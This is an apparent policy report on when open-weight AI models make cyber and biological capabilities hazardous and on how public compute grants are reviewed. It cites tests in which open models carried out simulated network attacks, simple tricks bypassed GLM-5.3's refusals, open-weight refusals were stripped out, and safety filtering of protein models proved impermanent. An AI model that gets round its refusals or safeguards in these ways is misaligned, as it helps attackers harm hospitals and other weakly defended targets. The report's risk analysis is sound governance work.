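An average can hide the result that matters most for judging a hazard. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes took this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of ten attempts, but an attacker who can tolerate nine failed attempts has little need for a more reliable model.

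Failed attempts also cost little. At the developers' own prices, a full 100-million-token run on the network cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic used its lead roughly as Pilz and colleagues recommend. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave trusted defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's own researchers, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

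Five months after the announcement, the same post concluded that the head start was over. GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, and Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple tricks bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. The safeguard figures also matter less than they seem to because, as AISI and CAISI both point out, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals entirely. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten long exploit-building exercises, where nothing in the request sounded criminal.

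The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's post and the six-to-seven-month gap on Epoch AI's index measure slightly different things. Fasano and colleagues describe a skill that both models have, while the index scores how well a model performs across several tests. GLM-5.3 could have the skill and still use it less reliably than Mythos Preview. Its developer, Z.ai, made a more modest claim, as GLM-5.3 came behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests on the Chrome flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

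Five to seven months is a reasonable estimate of preparation time in cyber. That time could shorten if an open-weight developer catches up with the April jump, or lengthen if the leading companies keep their strongest models private for longer.

### How fast defenders can fix flaws

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser shows what defenders can do with that time. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The number rose to 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mythos Preview helped find and fix 271 bugs in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

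At the 2025 pace, fixing those 271 bugs would have taken nine to fourteen months. With a preparation time of five to seven months, Firefox users would have been exposed to any attacker with a comparable model for two to nine months. At April's pace, the work took less than three weeks. At least for one well-run project, AI shortened the time defenders needed by far more than it shortened the time before attackers caught up.

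Much of that gain came from organisation. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers began with small experiments using the older Claude Opus 4.6, watching it as it worked, and then ran many copies at once, each on its own file. The team also had to connect the search to its normal process for handling security bugs, which includes discarding duplicates and tracking each bug. Most organisations have no comparable team. A small business or a hospital depends on its suppliers for fixes and then has to install them.

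Security fixes can also create a hazard. Firefox's code is public, so people can see a fix before users receive it in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received them. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A head start of several months doesn't help much here, because each fix starts a new race that ends when users update. It helps more to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which software makers can do themselves. Users who are slow to install updates will still be exposed for longer.

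### Is the alarm about open weights misplaced?

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them as much as attackers do. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that has stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

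Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' safety practices, replied to Delangue that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. He thinks the industry should not openly release dangerous capabilities at all.

Each is partly right, because they describe different defenders. Hugging Face is a technology company whose own engineers can start using an open model the day it comes out. An open release may even shorten the time such organisations need to prepare. Hospitals gain much less from the same release and are at least as attractive to criminals.

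A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in the autumn of 2026, which commentators named "Black October", made some supporters of open models reconsider. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long argued for open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the wave marked the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He expected the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levelled off. But he also took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now patching the internet.

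The hazard depends partly on how many flaws attackers find before defenders do, which nobody can count reliably. Disclosure counts can't settle the question because they include only flaws that defenders know about, many of which defenders found using AI. Some attackers are certainly using these tools too. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as Axios also noted.

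The cyber evidence meets the first three conditions for a hazard: breaking into a weakly defended network takes a fixed level of skill, the models are free to download, and an attacker needs little beyond a computer and some money. Only some targets are defended. The hazard to neglected systems therefore arrived between June and October 2026, as successive open models became able to carry out attacks by themselves.

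It is still unknown when the capability becomes hazardous to well-defended systems. The simulated networks have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their builders deliberately gave each one a path to success. A model that completes one may therefore fail against a bank. A bank's defenders also respond to attacks, so a stronger model remains an advantage, and the fixed threshold in the first condition may not exist there.

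### Biological safeguards and open models

The leading companies began to treat biological misuse as a present danger in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including automated filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" capability in biology, its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in causing serious biological harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI called the step precautionary.

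Those decisions give a rough date for when preparation time in biology began. If the relevant capability first appeared at the frontier in mid-2025, it became hazardous in many hands once open models reached the same level, provided the other conditions also held.

According to OpenAI's evidence, open models had not reached that level by August 2025. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as it could by training it further in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still fell short of o3, an older closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level. This was a stricter test than most developers apply to an open release, though OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to publish.

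By June 2026, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models that first prompted the stronger safeguards. If skill in biology keeps pace with general ability, the preparation time that began in May 2025 lasted at most thirteen months.

No official evaluation has confirmed this for biology itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But the test scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently gave useless advice would score as badly as one that gave expert help.

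The latest official work on stronger open models covers hacking but not biology. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills, and AISI cautions against applying its comparison of open and closed models to other fields.

Tests of closed models suggest that written knowledge is no longer scarce. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they outscored every human expert on its question-and-answer tests. The evidence from tasks that required a series of actions was positive but less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, found mixed changes since earlier models and no distinct step up. This may be partly because models near the top of a test have little room to improve. Where a test has a ceiling, open models tend to catch up, as the theory of "meek" measures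 predicts.

SecureBio's second report also shows how a closed developer can replace a faulty model. With its external filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on a test of whether it would help people evade biosecurity screening. It refused every request with the full set of safeguards on. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request. A developer that had already published the weights could not have withdrawn the faulty version.

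### Do test scores show real help to novices?

Researchers disagree about how strongly a high score on a biology benchmark indicates danger. Novices would matter most, since a trained virologist already has much of the knowledge, but a benchmark tests the model alone and doesn't measure how much it helps a novice.

Two randomised trials published in February 2026 gave novices access to language models and compared them with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure refers to the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On many of the tests, novices with a model came close to human experts or beat them.

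Even on written tests, access to a model did not always raise scores. On long written answers about virology, the group with a model scored 0.53 and the group without one scored 0.58, a difference too small to mean much.

The other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had novices carry out complex biological procedures in a physical laboratory. It was the largest and longest trial of its kind. Participants with access to models needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. But the paper concludes that a model's good results on knowledge tests may overstate how much it helps in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

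The laboratory study offers an explanation. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognising healthy cells by eye, and people learn it more easily by watching than by reading.

The two results are consistent because models remove much of the shortage of knowledge but much less of the shortage of practical skill, which is the third condition for a hazard. In the formula *N* × *w* × *s*, open models have raised *N* for biology, but the shortage of laboratory skill has kept *s* low.

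That bottleneck could weaken. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may understate how much the models of late 2026 could help a novice, especially if those models can correct the novice's work from video. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already know the basic techniques. A model that supplies the specialist knowledge they lack might raise their chance of success far more than a beginner's.

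Biology is also where a mistake about the date would do the most harm, because defence takes so long. A software company can send out a fix in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes many months even in an emergency. A year or so is therefore little time to prepare, and it makes sense to act as if the hazard has arrived before anyone has proved that it has. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* appeared in September 2026, before any such attack had occurred. It imagines the first one, traces the decisions by developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to it, and makes nine predictions that later events can test.

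### Specialised biological models

The general frontier is a poor guide to the biological risk from models that work only on proteins or genomes. These models are much smaller than general language models because they train mostly on biological data. Even a small public grant would provide enough computing to train AlphaFold many times over. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools, such as those that predict how a virus interacts with its host, could help someone develop a weapon.

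The lead time that protects against other dangers may hardly exist for these models. A university laboratory can be the first to build one, and developers usually publish the weights, so a new capability may be available to everyone from the first day, leaving no time to prepare. The time to prepare can also be short for a closed model, as when academics quickly reproduced AlphaFold 2.

Developers' main safeguard has been to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. Earlier work on language models found that undoing this safeguard takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing refusals that a developer adds after training.

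Biological models may be different. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measured how much compute it took to restore the ability that filtering targeted, using protein models of several sizes trained on data with different amounts of filtering. According to AISI's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), filtering weakened the targeted ability and left others largely alone, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training by someone else. Developers who cite filtered data as the reason an open release is safe are therefore relying on a safeguard that may be temporary.

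The number of people who can use such a model limits this hazard. Unlike a general chatbot, which answers questions in plain language, a protein model produces predictions that take training to interpret and a laboratory to test. Many of the people who can use one are scientists doing legitimate work, including the researchers who would have to design the defences. This limit may weaken if general models learn to operate specialised ones for users. A novice could then combine an open language model with an open protein model, and the combination could be dangerous even if one model were further behind the frontier than the other.

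## How soon could a public allocation reach a hazardous capability?

A project with the largest standard British grant would need roughly one to four years to reproduce a capability that a leading company first reached in 2026, if it trained a model from scratch. An open-weight release would probably give the project the same capability within about half a year, and anyone with $4 million could rent the same computing without applying for a grant. A public grant therefore rarely determines when a hazard arrives. The main exceptions are specialised models, especially in biology, that an academic team may be the first to train and publish.

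### Calculating the wait

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes *F* FLOP when the capability first appears. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year, the same capability takes *F*/*e*ᵂ after *W* years. An allocation of *A* FLOP that grows by a factor of *p* each year has by then reached *A* × *p*ᵂ. The project can train the model once the two amounts are equal, which gives

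*W* = ln(*F*/*A*) / ln(*p* × *e*)

The formula for the lag has the same numerator but divides by ln(*c* × *e*), where *c* is the growth of frontier compute. The wait is longer than the lag whenever *c* is larger than *p*. At *c* = 5, *p* = 1.49 and *e* = 3, it is 1.8 times as long. For the largest standard British grant and a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the lag is 2.3 years and the wait is 4.2 years. The lag will have grown to 4.2 years by the time the project reproduces the capability, because the capability will then be 4.2 years old.

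Companies have not disclosed how much compute they used to train their 2026 models. A range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP is reasonable. The upper end matches outside estimates for Anthropic's Mythos. The lower end allows for the possibility that the best models used much less compute than the largest training runs, or that a dangerous skill requires less compute than was used to train the first model that showed it.

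The largest standard grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, supplies 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so *F*/*A* is between 55 and 549. With *p* = 1.49 and *e* = 3, the wait is 4.01/1.50 = 2.7 years at the low end and 6.31/1.50 = 4.2 years at the high end. Counting from December 2026, the grant would reach the capability between the summer of 2029 and early 2031. At *e* = 20 the wait is 1.2 to 1.9 years, so the grant would reach it in 2028.

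These dates could be off by several months in either direction. A capability that appeared in spring 2026 has already had eight months of efficiency gains, which shortens the wait by about half a year. But if a team spends half its hours on experiments, the wait grows by five or six months at *e* = 3, and the time needed to carry out the project lengthens it further.

The wait for an open-weight release is much shorter, about five to seven months for cyber skills. Downloading a model is therefore faster than training one from scratch by two to four years at *e* = 3, and by roughly seven to seventeen months at *e* = 20. The wait formula describes what a grant can do only until someone publishes a good enough model.

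### What a larger grant changes

A grant ten times as large brings the date forward by ln 10 / ln(*p* × *e*) years, so the size of the grant matters less when methods improve faster. The gain is about 1.5 years at *e* = 3 and 0.7 years at *e* = 20.

| Allocation | Wait at *e* = 3 | Wait at *e* = 10 | Wait at *e* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, 10,000 GPU-hours | 6.0 to 7.5 years | 3.3 to 4.2 years | 2.6 to 3.3 years |
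| Largest standard UK grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2.7 to 4.2 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years | 1.2 to 1.9 years |
| Ten times larger, 14 million GPU-hours | 1.1 to 2.7 years | 0.6 to 1.5 years | 0.5 to 1.2 years |

A grant of 14 million GPU-hours would take all of Isambard-AI for three and a half months, so a programme could make one only by turning almost everyone else away. Programmes make smaller changes in practice. Britain raised its ceiling from 1 million to 1.4 million GPU-hours in 2026, which brought the date forward by less than three months at *e* = 3 and by about five weeks at *e* = 20.

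Allocations may not grow as assumed, because a programme gets *p* = 1.49 only when it buys new machines. If it granted the same hours on the same machine every year, *p* would be 1 and the wait at *e* = 3 would increase to between 3.6 and 5.7 years.

### Renting the same hours

GPU-hours can also be rented commercially. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices 1.4 million hours cost $3.8 million to $4.9 million.

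The same formula applies to somebody who rents with a fixed budget, with *p* now standing for the yearly fall in rental prices. Rental prices may fall more slowly than 1.49× a year, because providers also have to charge for electricity, cooling and buildings. Chip price data usually leave these out, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about its own series. Rental prices also move with demand. The October index was 4.6% higher than a month earlier, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as very hard to rent, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Public computing partly protects grant holders from these swings, but this shifts the date by months at most.

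Renters with larger budgets reach any given capability earlier. At *e* = 3 and *F* = 10²⁷, a budget of $3.8 million is enough to train the model after 4.2 years, $38 million after 2.7 years and $380 million after 1.1. By the time a professor with a large public grant could train it, dozens of companies would have been able to do so for at least a year and a half. If any of them had published the weights, the professor's grant would make no difference to anyone else's access.

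The number of people involved is also small. The *AI open access call* could fund at most five projects at its ceiling. The expected number of attacks is *N* × *w* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people who can use the capability. Five more university teams or firms that UKRI has vetted add almost nothing to *N*, which would rise sharply only if one of those teams released its model or a thief copied the weights.

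A public grant is therefore the deciding factor when no open-weight model has the capability, no company has a commercial reason to train one that does, the training costs more than a laboratory can pay, and the team intends to publish. General-purpose language models almost never meet these conditions, because companies compete to build them, but specialised scientific models can. A biological model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need about 770,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2.1 million to rent. Few biology departments could pay that, but the largest standard British grant would easily cover it, and there would be no wait.

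### Falling compute needs and the power to stop a training run

Efficiency gains also affect how well governments could stop training they judged too dangerous. Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that they are losing this ability. Under the plan he wants to keep possible, governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that raises general capabilities. People could still use existing models.

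Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make the plan unworkable and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is continued efficiency gains, which force governments to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually a dangerous model can be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and in the extreme case a single consumer graphics card would be enough. He also lists publishing the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

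How quickly this happens depends on where the annual efficiency gain falls in Barnett's range of 3× to 60×. Training a model of 10²⁷ FLOP in one year, at the speed assumed here for public grants, would occupy about 88,000 H100s. After four years of gains at 3×, an equivalent model would need about 1,100 H100s, and a government could probably still find an installation of that size. The requirement would fall to a single H100 in under four years at 20×, and in under three at 60×. Barnett's case for acting now is much stronger at the upper rates, which have the weakest evidence.

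The rate would probably fall if governments imposed the plan. A ban on large runs would leave followers with fewer new models to distil and fewer new methods to copy, so the gain might drop towards the 1.6× to 3× measured for pre-training. But Barnett warns that models able to do AI research could keep improving methods without any large training run, so he wants restraint to begin before such models exist. He also accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which he considers a reason to act early.

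His claim that running a model is much harder to police than training one holds up well, even though open models have grown. He estimates that the top open models are around one terabyte. Kimi K3 is almost three times that size, so it needs at least 30 chips. Renting 30 H100s costs about $82 an hour. A monitoring scheme that detected every cluster of that size would have to cover a large share of the world's universities and many ordinary firms.

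The plan barely covers specialised models. Barnett states that thresholds work only if models trainable below them are harmless, and a protein model can be far below any threshold a government would set for language models. His argument also doesn't settle the nearer hazards, because he is concerned with systems that could cause a catastrophe or help to build one that could. An open model that breaks into neglected company networks can do great damage without being such a system.

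He wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers towards remote access on a few large, trackable machines. A public allocation on a national supercomputer already works that way, because the operator knows who every user is and the chips stay in one building. If a government closed its programme and gave universities money for their own servers instead, the same researchers would have similar computing in hundreds of places.

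### What allocators check now

Allocators check who the applicants are, where they are and whether the science is good, but they ask much less about what a finished model could do.

Eligibility rules come first. In the British open access call, an academic who leads a project must be employed at lecturer level or equivalent. Applicants to the EU's older supercomputers must be based in one of more than 40 countries that EuroHPC JU lists. Sweden has some of the most detailed rules. NAISS (2026), which runs the country's academic supercomputers, allows access only to users who are physically in the EU or certain other countries, and forbids using a VPN to get around this. It may screen users, organisations and projects against sanctions lists, and may suspend access without notice. Users must not transfer model weights to sanctioned countries or organisations, including through shared repositories.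 Sweden has these rules partly because it buys American hardware under contracts that include American export rules.

In the scientific review that comes next, reviewers scored proposals to the British call against four criteria. Three concern scientific quality and the need for computing. The fourth covers "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". A reviewer could raise a dangerous capability there, but the guidance includes no instruction to look for one. Reviewers do not score the form's section on trusted research, which covers the security of international collaborations. The call's priority areas include engineering biology and medical research, and an earlier UK government call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), invited projects in biosciences and defence.

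European reviewers also judge merit. The criteria in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. According to Texas Tech University, a committee in the American NAIRR pilot with a representative from each organisation that supplies computing matches projects to machines, and project leaders later report on their progress.

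Terms of use give operators strong powers once a project is running. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, people may use Isambard-AI only for the project they described, must answer due-diligence questions accurately and must provide information about their work when the university needs it to check compliance. The university can stop any program and close accounts that pose a security risk. American rules are broadly similar. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, a US Department of Energy laboratory, bans malicious activities, while the national ACCESS programme leaves users to work out which export rules apply to them (ACCESS's *Acceptable Use*).

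It is less clear how often anyone checks how the machine is used. When a member of the House of Lords asked in April 2026 what monitoring or audit stops people from misusing the AI Research Resource to infringe copyright, the minister described access agreements and penalties, including withdrawal of computing, but no routine inspection (Parallel Parliament). UKRI's grant terms for Isambard-AI, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, require ethics approval and checks on partners, but these duties apply to the university's work of building and running the machine, which the terms define to exclude users' own research.

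Isambard-AI's users undertake to pass on their useful results to the public, and ACCESS grants time for open research that researchers intend to publish. These rules suit most science, but if a team develops a model with a dangerous skill, they push the team towards publishing it, which cannot be undone.

### Scaling review with the size of the project

Some public computing programmes already review larger grants more closely. UKRI staff look only briefly at a Gateway application. EuroHPC JU assesses small industrial requests continuously and sends large ones to a panel of experts, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025). Britain's DiRAC facility, which serves compute-heavy science, reviews a small project if it uses less than 50% of its time and a large one if it uses less than 80%, according to *FAIR-Compute* (2026). These checks protect computing time from waste and do not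 address misuse.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, recommends using training compute to decide which models get closer scrutiny, which would leave small companies and academics alone. It also recommends a way of updating the threshold as methods improve. The legal thresholds are far too high to be useful to an allocator, though. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the largest standard British grant supplies less than a fifth of that. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a retrained model as a new one if the retraining used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times what the grant supplies.

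An allocator could set its own, lower trigger for review without adding much work. With a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, worth about $22 million, the open access call could fund at most 16 projects of 500,000 hours or more. If a specialist spent two days on each, the reviews would take at most 32 working days. Giving two days to each of the roughly 350 projects on Isambard-AI would take three people a full year.

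GPU-hours alone are a poor guide to danger, however, because a team that retrains a strong open-weight model may need only a few hundred, too few to reach the trigger. The EU's rule partly deals with this by counting all the compute behind a model, including fine-tuning and the generation of training data. An allocator that copied the rule would ask which model a project starts from. It would also need to ask separately about biology, where modest runs can matter.

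The argument against any such review is that it would do more harm to research and defence than it would prevent. Nearly all the arithmetic above supports this. Someone who wants to cause harm would have no reason to submit a proposal under their own name and wait for a lottery when they could download a model the same afternoon, while legitimate teams would be held up by every delay. EuroHPC's science route promises access within a month of each deadline, so a further month of security review would double the wait, and a Gateway project has only three months to use its hours.

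Many of the people who would bear the burden work on safety. UKRI's terms for Isambard-AI list AI safety research first among its purposes, and the NAIRR Task Force (2023) recommended public computing in the United States partly to broaden the auditing and testing of AI systems. Reviewers would struggle to distinguish this work from the work that worries them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure computing, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. On an application form, a project that measures how easily someone can undo the filtering of a biological model looks almost the same as a project that undoes it.

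This objection is convincing for small grants and for general-purpose language models, where review would slow many people down without changing any date that matters. It is weaker for a large grant to train a biological model whose weights the team plans to publish. Such a grant can decide whether the model exists, and the applicant's good intentions offer no protection, since the danger comes from whoever downloads the model later. Such projects are few. The most useful question for these applicants is what they plan to release, and it is best asked before the award, when the allocator can still attach a condition to the grant.
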